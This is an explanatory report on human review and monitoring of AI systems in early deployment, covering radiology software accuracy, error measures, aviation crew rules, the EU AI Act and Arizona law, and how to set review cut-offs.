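# Human oversight of AI accuracy in early deployment: who checks the system and why staff are kept

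## What people do when they check an AI system in early use

Human oversight of an AI system means checking its work or watching it run to catch errors before they hurt anyone. Hospitals check software that reads medical images, and driverless car companies have staff watch from inside the car or from a distant control room. This oversight matters most in the first months at a new site, when nobody has yet measured how often the system makes mistakes with that hospital's patients or on that city's roads.

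In February 2024, radiologists reading emergency X-rays at Semmelweis University in Budapest had access to BoneView, a commercial program that looks for fractures. The department had brought it into clinical use less than three months earlier. *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography* (Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues, 2026) describes how the images were handled. A clinician who suspected a fracture after examining a patient ordered an X-ray. A radiographer took the image, which was saved in the hospital's digital archive and copied to BoneView. The program scored the image and returned "positive" for a score of 90% or more, "doubt" for 50% to 90%, or "negative" for anything lower. This result was saved next to the image in the archive. A radiology resident (a doctor still in specialist training) wrote a first reading, and a specialist verified it. Both could consult the program's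 result, but the hospital did not require them to.

One patient in the study, a 44-year-old man, had kicked a stone and had an egg-sized swelling on his left ankle. BoneView marked a small piece of bone there as a fracture. It was an *os subfibulare*, a harmless extra bone, and the experienced radiologist who settled the study's reference answers ruled out a fracture. Another patient, a 41-year-old woman with a sore wrist, had a fracture that showed only as a faint line from the side. Neither BoneView nor the reporting radiologist found it.

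Over 13 days that February, the program and the radiologists disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The program found 57 fractures that the radiologists missed, and the radiologists found 37 that the program missed. So a person who checks such a system is comparing one fallible reading with another, and the comparison won't reveal a mistake that both make, as happened with the woman's wrist.

### Before, during and after early deployment

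Early deployment is the period between testing and settled use, when a system does real work but its accuracy at that site is not yet well established. The imaging programme in *Construction and application of high‐quality development model for public hospitals* went through all three stages. In testing, staff ran the software on 10,000 old cases for which expert radiologists had already agreed the right answer. Early deployment was a three-month pilot in which the software and a radiologist read each new case independently, and a senior radiologist ruled wherever they differed. Once the software and the radiologist agreed in more than 90% of cases, the hospital moved to full use, with a monthly performance audit and a radiologist still making the final decision.

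Many hospitals add a stage of silent running (called a "silent trial" or "shadow mode" in medical papers), in which the system processes real cases but its outputs are only recorded. Although this happens on site with current patients, it is still testing, because nobody's treatment depends on the outputs. It can't show how staff will react to the outputs, because they never see them. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found huge variation in how hospitals run these trials, and no formal guidelines for them.

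Early deployment starts on the day an output can first change what happens to somebody. Its end is harder to date because it depends on evidence rather than on how much time has passed, and a site can return to early deployment later. Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists for *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, and some thought that any change in hardware or software should trigger a new check of the system's performance. Ten of the 16 were doing no continuing checks, mostly because their projects had not got past early validation.

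### Reviewers and monitors

A reviewer is a person who checks individual outputs of the system, before or after they take effect. The specialist in Budapest is a reviewer, and so is a colleague who compares last month's reports with the software's results. A monitor is a person who watches the system while it operates and can intervene, such as the safety driver in a self-driving test car.

Reviewing and monitoring differ mainly in how much time the person has to think. A reviewer can take time over an X-ray, but a car at 50 km/h travels about 28 metres in the two seconds a monitor might need to understand the situation. The monitor must also notice that something is going wrong without being given a specific case to check.

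Johann Laux, who researches human oversight, makes a similar distinction in a podcast from the Oxford Internet Institute. People are "in the loop" when a system recommends something and they decide, and "on the loop" when the system acts on its own recommendations and they supervise it. These categories closely match reviewers and monitors, except that someone who audits last month's reports is neither in the loop nor on it. Hospital papers also use "monitoring" to mean tracking error rates over months, and reviewers do most of that.

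People check the system mostly by hand. The radiologists who spoke to Chow and colleagues commonly compared the software's results on past cases with the written reports. Some saved odd cases in a folder for a colleague in charge of AI, and others had a button to agree or disagree with the result.

Percentages from feedback buttons are easy to misread. At the Montreal Heart Institute, clinicians can rate the output of AI models that read heart images. *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform* (Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues, 2026) records 638 ratings over 13 weeks, of which 78.1% were positive. Of the 140 negative ratings, 41 were for a missed finding that mattered clinically, 33 for a disputed measurement, and 19 for the wrong images or the wrong side of the body. But the ratings covered only 14.9% of the reports, and clinicians looked more often at flagged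 or disputed cases than at the rest, so the 78.1% is not an estimate of accuracy, as the paper points out.

Several kinds of people do this work, and how many of each to employ is a separate decision.

- Domain experts, such as radiologists, judge an output against their own professional reading of the same case.
- Trained reviewers have no such profession behind them but have learned to check one kind of output against written instructions.
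- Remote operators follow vehicles or other machines through cameras from a distance, and step in when one gets stuck or does something unsafe.
- Supplier staff trace and repair the faults that a site reports, though one radiologist told Chow and colleagues that the vendor had set up no way to report them.
- Outside auditors compare results across many sites, which is the purpose of the registry that the American College of Radiology has launched for imaging AI.

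### Counting the errors

A miss occurs when the system fails to report something that is there, and a false alarm occurs when it reports something that is not there. In an invented example, a system reads 1,000 X-rays, 100 of which show a fracture.

| | Fracture present | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System reports a fracture | 90 | 90 (false alarms) | 180 |
| System clears the image | 10 (misses) | 810 | 820 |
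| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all cases that are positive, here 100 of 1,000 (10%). Sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the system finds, 90 of 100 (90%). Specificity is the share of negative cases that it correctly clears, 810 of 900 (90%). The false omission rate is the share of cleared cases that are in fact positive, 10 of 820 (about 1.2%). Sensitivity and the false omission rate both reflect the same ten misses, but sensitivity measures them against the 100 positive cases and the false omission rate against the 820 cleared cases. The false omission rate is the one that matters to a patient whom the system has cleared and whom no person will look at again.

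Plain accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, is 90% in the table (900 of 1,000). A program that cleared every image would also be 90% accurate, but it would miss all 100 fractures. The three-month pilot's bar of "more than 90% agreement" therefore means little unless one knows how many of the cases were normal.

If sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% but the system is used in a clinic where only 10 in 1,000 patients have a fracture, it raises 108 alarms per 1,000 patients. Only 9 of these are real, compared with half of the alarms before. The false omission rate drops to about 0.1%. In a trauma centre where 300 in 1,000 patients have a fracture, the false omission rate rises to 4.5%, nearly four times the original figure, although the system is just as good at distinguishing broken bones from whole ones. *ESR Essentials*, from the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics,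 therefore recommends that hospitals report both kinds of measure and have their clinicians estimate the local prevalence.

Real figures are messier, mostly because somebody has to find out the right answers. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent trial, at seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester, of a system that selects which chest X-rays a radiologist should read first. To measure sensitivity, the team used 1,282 old X-rays from patients with confirmed lung cancer. With the settings they chose, the system picked out 1,229 (95.9%). For everything else they used 13,802 new X-rays requested by family doctors. Nobody checked which of those patients had cancer, so the team assumed that 1% did and calculated that the system would leave about one cancer among every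 1,895 X-rays it did not prioritise.

That figure leans hard on the assumption. The team tried prevalences from 0.5% to 2%, and specificity hardly moved. The false omission rate does move, though: at 2% the same arithmetic gives about one cancer in 950. The old X-rays also came only from patients whose original report had described an abnormality, so cancers that the radiologists had overlooked never entered the sensitivity figure. (The maker of the system and the supplier of the platform it ran on are both among the authors' employers.)

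Many studies treat the radiologist's report as the right answer, so when the software correctly flags something the radiologist missed, it counts as a false alarm. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* examines 11 cases in which the software flagged a rib fracture that the report did not mention. CT scans confirmed seven of these fractures, which the radiologist had missed. The researchers chose the 11 cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens.

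### Accuracy in tests and accuracy at a site

Test accuracy is how well a system does on the cases assembled to test it, while site accuracy is how well it does on the cases that turn up at a particular site. A system with excellent test accuracy can still do worse when a site first starts using it.

*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* first tested Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services and followed the women's records for 39 months. The system found 54.1% of the cancers, against 43.7% for the first human reader, at nearly the same specificity (94.3% against 95.2%). The study then ran the system on 9,266 cases at 12 sites, without affecting care. The data there differed enough from the earlier test data that the score cut-off needed resetting.

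The score cut-off determines which cases go to a person. If the images at a new site tend to score higher than the test images did, the old cut-off sends more healthy women for a second look. If they tend to score lower, more cancers fall below the cut-off. Either can happen without any change to the system itself. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) concludes that a cut-off set at one hospital needs local recalibration before another can use it, and that testing before launch does not replace tracking errors afterwards.

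Different patients are one cause of the gap. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a system that researchers tried on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity barely changed, from 85% to 86%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. Among the 900 patients without a fracture in the table above, that drop would raise the number of false alarms from 54 to 270, which a hospital that tracked only missed fractures would not notice.

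The evidence is mixed on how much equipment affects an AI system's accuracy. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* reports the variation described in its title and adds that most studies test a system at one site on one manufacturer's machine. But *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* found that one mammography system's sensitivity stayed between 76.9% and 79.9% on three makes of scanner in Britain, with larger differences between regions. Software can matter as much as scanners. In Montreal, Kadoury and colleagues found that some versions of a common programming library processed the images differently and gave inconsistent results, so they now ship every model with ten benchmark exams that a hospital can run to confirm that its copy behaves like the original.

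Sometimes a model's performance drops for several reasons at once. *The silent trial* describes a model that looked for blocked kidneys in infants. Its score for telling sick infants from healthy ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is a coin toss, fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50 in silent running. The mix of ages and affected sides had changed, and the images came in a different format. After the team corrected for these changes, the model scored between 0.85 and 0.91.

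Working habits are the hardest cause to predict because they concern how people use the output. In Budapest, BoneView on its own found 93.5% of the February fractures. Radiologists who could consult it reported 90.0%, only slightly more than the 89.0% radiologists had reported without it in November. Gurabi and colleagues can't say how often anyone looked at BoneView's results because nobody kept a record. The same causes apply to driverless cars in another form. A car tested on wide, dry streets may encounter snow, tram tracks, a different sensor or pedestrians with different crossing habits.

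Published evidence suggests that an AI system's accuracy usually falls at a new site, though by very different amounts. *Intelligence Architectures and Machine Learning Applications in Contemporary Spine Care* cites a review of radiology systems in which 81% of tests on outside data showed lower accuracy than the original, and about a quarter showed a large drop. There is much less evidence from systems in live use. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases for studies of medical AI after development and found 18 that qualified, only some of them about systems already guiding care.

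Even after regulators approve an AI device, a hospital often has to work out the device's accuracy at its own site, because the existing test results come from elsewhere. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised by December 2025, researchers could link only 2.5% to a registered trial on new patients (HealthDay, 2026). *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) points out that community hospitals, which have less money and fewer imaging physicists than the big academic centres, largely lack practical tools for measuring site accuracy.

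## Why staff are kept when the system already works

An organisation that does not know how accurate a system is at its own site has good reason to keep people checking it. Local accuracy data remove that reason, sometimes within months. But a hospital that is satisfied with its software's measured accuracy may still keep its radiologist, because unknown accuracy was only one of the reasons for having one. The table lists eight common reasons and what would end each of them.

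| Reason for keeping staff | What would end it |
|---|---|
| Nobody yet knows how accurate the system is at this site | Local results for the current version of the system and the current mix of cases |
| Rare, serious errors have not had time to appear | Long exposure, over far more cases or hours than it takes to measure everyday accuracy |
| People supply the correct answers against which the organisation measures the system | Nothing ends it fully, though the work can shrink to a sample |
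| The law requires a person | A change in the law |
| Someone must answer for harm | An arrangement that makes a named manager or the organisation answerable without a person on every case |
| Staff must take over when the system fails | A fallback that is safe without them and has worked in practice |
| The job includes tasks that the system does not do | Another system or another employee takes over those tasks |
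| A labour agreement or public opinion demands it | A new agreement, or acceptance by the people affected |

A hospital that keeps a radiologist because the law requires one will not change its staffing when the software's sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%. Asking a manager who wants to keep staff which accuracy result would persuade them to withdraw anyone can therefore help identify the reason. If no result would, the reason is probably the law, liability or the staff's other duties, and another year of accuracy data won't change the decision.

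### Evidence that takes months and evidence that takes years

Showing that a system rarely fails disastrously takes far more evidence than showing that it is accurate day to day. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed a driver-assistance software architect whose target is 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one failure in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need more than 11 years to accumulate that many hours. A few weeks of driving would show how often the cars brake for no reason, but the company still wouldn't know whether it had met the target. The architect thought his industry lacked the tools to show that it had.

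Past experience with a system also loses some of its value when the system gets a new task. A consultant on underwater vehicles told Bosch and colleagues about engineers who had given a vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. The $5 million vehicle had succeeded earlier with less autonomy, but this time it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop.

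However many cases a system handles, someone still has to find out which of its answers were right. A hospital usually learns that its software missed a fracture when someone else finds it. Researchers in Budapest could count 37 fractures that BoneView missed only because radiologists had read the same X-rays and found them. If the hospital had relied on BoneView alone, it would have recorded those 37 patients as healthy.

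Some errors become apparent without a reviewer. A car crash is hard to overlook, and a cancer that a mammography system misses will often appear later, which is why the British study described earlier followed women for 39 months. But such evidence comes late, and sometimes not at all, since a small fracture can heal without anyone knowing it was there. An organisation can therefore reduce this work to an audit sample, in which a person checks randomly chosen cases that the system did not refer. If it drops the audit sample too, it will not detect most of the misses.

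Staff also do work that the system doesn't attempt. A radiologist reading an X-ray for fractures may notice a tumour in the bone, decide that the patient needs a CT scan, or phone the surgeon. However accurately the system detects fractures, a hospital that removed the radiologist would have to find someone else to do these other tasks.

Taking over after a failure is a different task because it comes without notice. If a hospital's fracture-detection software fails, staff can read X-rays unaided, provided the hospital still employs people who can, and most of the images can wait an hour. Staff on a moving vehicle have much less time, a problem that aviation researchers have studied closely.

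### Why airliners still have two pilots

Autopilots handle most of a long flight, yet European rules require two pilots on large passenger jets. Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one sleep during the cruise while the other stays at the controls alone. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned research on whether this would be as safe as flying with both pilots on duty. In *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) drew on two simulator experiments, a large survey of pilots, interviews with industry and earlier studies. For each flight scenario, they asked what would replace the absent pilot.

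There was no adequate substitute for pilots' routine checks of each other's decisions. A computer can do some of this checking for predictable tasks, but not for every decision. In one simulated medical emergency, a pilot flying alone chose the wrong airport to divert to. The crew corrected the mistake only after the second pilot returned to the cockpit and they worked through the decision together.

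The second pilot also notices when the first falls ill or asleep. Rutten and colleagues cite an older simulation in which a fellow pilot took 90 seconds on average to spot subtle incapacitation, with a range of 30 seconds to four minutes. They found no instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation as well as a colleague can. A flight attendant could look in every 15 minutes, but might arrive late or fail to recognise mild confusion, and many cargo flights carry no cabin crew. In one of the experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the stretch with one pilot at the controls, and several pilots thought they had briefly nodded off.

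A sleeping pilot is not ready to take over immediately, because people are slower and less clear-headed after waking, a state called sleep inertia that can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeper has about 15 to 30 seconds to wake up, understand what is happening and put on an oxygen mask before losing useful consciousness. The pilot at the controls also cannot leave to use the toilet while the other sleeps, and waking the colleague early means handing the aircraft to someone who is still half asleep.

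The evidence is mixed. Crews handled an engine fire about as well after an interrupted rest period as they did in ordinary two-pilot flying, but the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began, and few crews took part. The manufacturers had not disclosed how their planned safety systems would work, so the researchers could not judge them. They concluded that an equivalent level of safety "can currently not be demonstrated", which is weaker than finding that the arrangement is dangerous. The report gives their opinion, not EASA's, but EASA reached much the same conclusion for present-day cockpits.

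EASA has also set out what could lead it to reconsider smaller crews. Manufacturers would first fit cockpits with better systems for reducing workload and monitoring the pilots' alertness and health. Airlines would then use those systems on ordinary flights with two pilots, and EASA would review the resulting data. The second pilot therefore stays on duty while the systems proposed as a replacement are tested, much as a radiologist stays on during early deployment.

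Flying from take-off to landing with only one pilot on board is a bigger step. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites American accident data from 1980 to 1989. Charter and other on-demand flights had 32 cases of pilot incapacitation and 32 deaths, all of them attributed to single-pilot flying. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and the other pilot brought the aircraft back safely every time. Luck is unlikely to explain every recovery, though the second pilot may not explain the whole difference between the two groups, because they flew different aircraft with different equipment.

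An airliner with a single pilot would have to be able to fly and land itself if that pilot collapsed, which makes it close to an autonomous aircraft. The pilot would mostly watch, and be useful mainly for decisions that nobody had foreseen. Going from two pilots to one therefore requires much of the same evidence as going to none.

Jobs are at stake in this dispute as well as safety. ECA, the European pilots' association, cites safety in opposing the removal of pilots from the flight deck. The trade publication AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) reported that EASA's pause followed strong union opposition, whereas EASA gives only technical reasons. Pilots have an interest in keeping their jobs, but they also know better than most people what a second pilot does during a night flight. The lack of substitutes for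 the second pilot's role in cross-checking and detecting illness is a problem regardless of who raises it. Even if engineers supplied those substitutes, the unions would still have to be persuaded.

### Laws that require a person

The EU AI Act sets extra requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including many medical devices and the software some employers use to sort job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and overrule its output, and stop it safely. Suppliers must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite conflicting evidence or to overlook what the machine did not flag.

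Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, must assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and must support them. It is otherwise free to organise its own resources. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces the wording in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*.

Neither article generally requires full review, in which a person checks every output. Under Article 14, oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, which seems to allow a monitor or an audit sample where the risk is low. But for remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, two competent people must separately confirm a match before the organisation acts on it. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where this rule is disproportionate under EU or national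 law.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. According to its preamble, this was mainly because technical standards were late, as were the national bodies and procedures for checking compliance. A European hospital that keeps a radiologist in October 2026 therefore can't give Article 14 as the legal reason, though other rules may require it to keep one. British rules, for example, require a person to sign X-ray reports. Once the duties apply, they will last as long as the system is in use, however accurate it is.

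Arizona has a narrower but stricter law. The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) covers health insurers that refuse to pay for treatment because they consider it medically unnecessary. Since the end of June 2026, the insurer's medical director has had to review each such denial individually before the insurer issues it. The same rule applies to prior authorisation, where a doctor asks the insurer to approve a treatment in advance. The director must use independent medical judgment and "may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source".

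The enacted text of Arizona's HB 2175 never mentions AI, though supporters present it as a law about AI. *Physicians Celebrate New Law to Regulate Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare, Medical Claims*, from the state's medical association (ArMA), quotes the bill's sponsor calling it a step towards halting the use of AI in medical decisions. An earlier version from the Arizona Legislature barred insurers from using AI to deny claims, but the state Senate then replaced the whole text, as the Arizona House of Representatives' *HB 2175* summary records.

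Under the final wording, an insurer may still have software recommend a denial, as long as the medical director reviews the case and does not rely on the software alone. Approvals need no such review. This difference makes sense if legislators were mainly worried about patients going without care, since a wrongful denial can harm a patient's health, while the insurer bears the cost of a wrongful approval. However, the law sets no minimum review time and does not require the director to record how they reached the decision, so a director who signed off on denials in bulk might be hard to catch.

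In some fields, organisations keep people overseeing the system only because the law requires it. An architect of defence surveillance systems told Bosch and colleagues that his country's law makes a human responsible for lethal decisions, and that this law, rather than the technology, stops his organisation from giving the system more autonomy. He also expected the law to change quickly in a war. If he is right, the legal requirement could end without the system becoming any more accurate.

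### An employer's duties stay with the employer

The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers in American factories to protect workers from serious recognised hazards. According to the National Law Review, buying a safety system does not transfer that duty to the vendor or an algorithm. The federal safety agency has issued no special rules for AI in safety programmes.

Existing rules often require people to do certain tasks. Before someone repairs a machine, for example, workers must cut its power and lock the switch so that nobody can restart it. An AI camera can spot a missing lock, but people must carry out the procedures, train the staff and do the periodic inspections. AI can watch the area around a press, but the factory still needs the physical guard. The article also recommends, as advice rather than law, that employers test a system under real site conditions, test it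 again after changes to equipment or layout, and have people decide whether to stop or restart work.

The employer is liable for an injury if nobody was watching the system and somebody should have been. That liability does not by itself require a person to watch the system all day. A company may pay someone to monitor it because of the risk, or reasonably decide not to if the site has a good record, except where a rule requires people to do a particular task.

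### Who takes the blame

Organisations often keep a person so that someone can answer for harm. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, argues that a human operator can end up taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

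One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft while struggling to understand what it was doing. Much of the public discussion blamed pilot error. She draws attention to the automation, which had taken over most of the flying and left pilots with little practice for taking control when it disconnected.

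A reviewer without enough time will catch fewer errors and may still take the blame for the ones she misses. Suppose a hospital gives a radiologist 600 X-rays to sign in an eight-hour shift that software has already cleared. She has 48 seconds for each, with no breaks. If she misses a fracture, the report carries her signature, although the hospital set the pace and the supplier built the software. Caitlin Andrews notes in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* that how closely an overseer followed the supplier's instructions will matter if the technology causes harm. She also quotes Johannes Walter, an economics researcher, who complains that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

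Elish's argument has limits. Some operators have the means to prevent a failure but neglect to use them, and it is fair to hold them responsible. Removing the operator also does not guarantee that the blame moves to the manufacturer; an injured patient might find that nobody accepts it. Her argument does rule out keeping a person for accountability while denying them control. Article 26 partly addresses this by requiring authority and support as well as training. An organisation that only wants somebody to be answerable can name the manager who chose the system and set its score cut-off, since that manager could have decided otherwise.

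### Plans to withdraw people step by step

Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in industries including telecoms, defence, banking and energy. Their organisations use generative AI to write software or build it into their products. A person normally reviewed the AI's output before anyone acted on it, and one bank required a person in the loop for every AI system. Many interviewees expected people to move from reviewing outputs to monitoring the system and intervening only occasionally. Few organisations had made this change, and no interviewee described one that already let AI run with only limited supervision.

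The underwater-vehicle consultant said that people should always be in the loop at the start, and that as confidence grows "we can see how we can incrementally release the human". This gradual approach suits cases where staff are kept only until there is enough evidence to trust the system, because each step yields data for the next, but it works poorly where the law requires a person, since that requirement stays until the law is amended.

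These are the expectations of a small group chosen for their experience, most of whom were talking about software development. They show how senior people plan to proceed, but not whether errors rise after the reviewers leave. Several interviewees also raised a problem that could disrupt the plan: junior staff who rely on AI may never learn to judge its work, and experienced staff can lose the skill. A hospital that intends to audit a sample of X-rays permanently will need someone in ten years who can read them without help.

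### What it costs to keep people, and to keep a good system waiting

In the invented hospital from the table of 1,000 X-rays, the software cleared 820 images, ten of which showed a fracture. If a radiologist spends two minutes on each cleared image, checking all of them takes about 27 hours, or 2.7 hours for each missed fracture, assuming she finds all ten. In the clinic where only 10 patients in 1,000 have a fracture, the software clears 892 images and misses one fracture, so the radiologist spends almost 30 hours finding it. Checking takes that time away from other patients, so a check that is well worth making in a trauma centre may be a poor use of a radiologist's time in the clinic.

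Removing people costs money too. Rutten, Zon and Roelen expected airlines and manufacturers to pay for new automation, procedures and training before one pilot could rest during the cruise. They expected no economic gain unless regulators also changed the limits on pilots' working hours, and found no sign of such a change. The engineering lead at the bank that required a person for every system admitted to Bosch and colleagues that the policy slowed things down, but he thought the lower risk was worth it.

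Delay can also hurt patients. During silent running, the system may correctly flag a fracture that the radiologist missed, and nobody acts on it. A hospital can justify this for a few weeks while it tests whether the system works on its patients, but continuing becomes harder to justify with each month of good results.

Keeping a reviewer need not reduce the system's benefits, as long as the reviewer uses its output. In Budapest, BoneView alone found slightly more of the fractures than the radiologists who could consult it, but a hospital without radiologists would have missed the fractures that only they found. A careful second look wherever BoneView and the radiologist disagreed could have caught fractures that one or the other had missed, though it would have taken more time and probably led to some extra false alarms.

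## Choosing the accuracy measure and setting the threshold

A hospital that wants its radiologists to read fewer images has to choose two figures, which people often confuse because both are called "thresholds". The score cut-off determines what happens to a single case. If software scores every mammogram for signs of cancer, the hospital might have a radiologist read only those that score above 0.05. The reduction threshold determines whether the hospital may leave any mammograms unread. The hospital might require that no more than one in 1,000 of the women the software clears turns out to have cancer.

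The British study of Google's mammography system used both figures. The study's managers agreed beforehand how far the system could fall short of a human reader. During silent running at two London screening services, the system would have recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women for further tests, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks the team raised the cut-off, and the system's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

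A test result holds only for the cut-off used in the test. Suppose a hospital meets its reduction threshold with a cut-off of 0.05 and then raises the cut-off to 0.20 to save more time. Its radiologists stop reading more images, which are riskier than the ones they had already skipped, so the hospital has to test the system again at the new cut-off.

### Why plain accuracy is the wrong measure

In *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, Bernstein, Chung and colleagues (2026) examined 114,229 screening mammograms from the University of California, San Francisco. In 864 cases, doctors diagnosed breast cancer within a year. A program that called every mammogram normal would find none of these cancers, yet its accuracy would be 99.2%. The radiologists who originally read the images found 716 of the cancers, but their accuracy was only 91.8%, mainly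 because they also recalled healthy women 9,176 times.

Sensitivity and specificity avoid this problem, but they are hard to interpret when software removes images from the radiologists' pile. Fan, Thompson and colleagues (2023) explain why in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. Researchers usually test such software on old images that radiologists have already read, and assume that the radiologists would have made the same decisions about the remaining images. Under that assumption, removing images can lose cancers that the radiologists found but can't add any, so sensitivity stays the same or falls. It can also prevent false alarms but can't cause any, so specificity stays the same or rises. Even software that removed images at random would show this pattern. The hospital still has to decide whether preventing false alarms is worth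 missing some cancers.

### Gross, net and adjusted false omission rates

Bernstein and colleagues scored their mammograms with Mirai, an open-source program that estimates the risk of breast cancer within a year. They calculated what would have happened if radiologists had never seen the images that scored at or below a given threshold. The last column of the table depends on an assumption explained below.

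| Score cut-off | Readings removed | Cancers left unread | Of these, cancers that radiologists had found | Change in missed cancers if radiologists do better on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 11,287 (10%) | 3 | 2 | 42 fewer |
| 0.05 | 41,127 (36%) | 49 | 30 | 9 fewer |
| 0.20 | 85,220 (75%) | 223 | 141 | 121 more |

The gross false omission rate is the ordinary false omission rate, which counts every cancer among the cleared cases. At a cut-off of 0.20, it is 223 out of 85,220, or 0.26%.

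The net false omission rate counts only the cancers that radiologists had found. They had missed 82 of the 223, so a human reading would not have helped those women. The other 141 women would have lost a diagnosis, which gives a net rate of 0.17%. A hospital needs this figure to estimate the harm from the change.

The adjusted false omission rate also allows for radiologists getting better at reading the remaining images. They might improve because they have fewer images to read, a larger share of those images show cancer, or they know that the software flagged them as suspicious. At a cut-off of 0.20, the remaining images include 66 cancers that radiologists had missed. If they now found 30% of these, they would detect about 20 more cancers, which would reduce the extra misses from 141 to 121 and give an adjusted rate of 0.14%.

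At a cut-off of 0.05, radiologists would miss 30 cancers that they had found before, but the remaining images include 129 that they had missed. Under the same assumption, they would now find 30% of those 129, or about 39, which more than offsets the loss. Bernstein and colleagues therefore estimate "no additional missed cancers" while radiologists read 36% fewer images.

The paper describes the 30% figure as hypothetical and the true figure as unknown, and it recommends no particular cut-off. If radiologists found only 10% of the cancers they had missed, the hospital would miss about 17 more cancers than before, and if they did not improve at all, it would miss 30 more. They would have to find 23% for the hospital to miss no more cancers than before. The assumption looks weakest at a cut-off of 0.02, where radiologists still read 90% of the images but are assumed to find 44 extra cancers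 because their workload is slightly lighter. Bernstein and colleagues accept that the gain probably varies with the cut-off, and they propose an experiment in which radiologists read the same images with and without the software.

Even if the totals balanced, different women would be diagnosed. About 30 would lose a diagnosis they would have received before, and others would gain one. A hospital may reasonably accept that exchange, but "no additional missed cancers" is a poor way to describe it to the women who lose a diagnosis.

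### Weighing a review against a miss

Bernstein and colleagues chose the cut-off of 0.20 using Youden's index, a common method that picks the score with the highest sum of sensitivity and specificity. The paper calls the result "mathematically optimal", but adding the two percentages fixes how much a missed cancer counts relative to an unnecessary reading. With 864 cancers and 113,365 healthy cases, one cancer counts as much as about 131 healthy cases, so the method will leave a cancer unread to avoid about 131 unnecessary readings.

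Fan and colleagues use a similar weight for a much more serious mistake. Their estimate, taken from earlier research, is that American radiologists treat finding a cancer as 162 times as important as correctly clearing a healthy woman. It is based on how often radiologists recall women in practice, and assumes that experienced radiologists strike the right balance. A wrongly recalled woman faces more scans and perhaps a biopsy, while an unnecessary reading takes a radiologist a few minutes. Yet Youden's index gives an unnecessary reading slightly more weight than radiologists give a false recall.

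A hospital can instead state its costs and derive the cut-off from them. Let *p* be the probability that a case the system would clear is really positive, *c* the chance that a reviewer would catch it, *M* the cost of a miss and *R* the cost of a review. If nobody reviews the case, the expected cost is *p* × *M*. If somebody does, the hospital pays *R* and still bears the cost of the positives that the reviewer overlooks, *p* × (1 − *c*) × *M*. Review is the cheaper choice when

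*p* × *c* × *M* > *R*

Suppose a review costs $10, a miss costs $50,000 and the reviewer catches 80% of the positives. The hospital should refer a case when *p* exceeds 10 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000), which is 0.025%, or one in 4,000. If the reviewer caught only 40%, the threshold would double to 0.05%, because a less effective review is worth its cost in fewer cases.

This version of the rule leaves out the reviewer's false alarms. In San Francisco, radiologists recalled about 8% of the healthy women. If each false recall cost $200, false recalls would add roughly $16 to the average cost of a review, and the cut-off would rise to about 0.065%, or one in 1,500. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) includes both kinds of reviewer error in its version.

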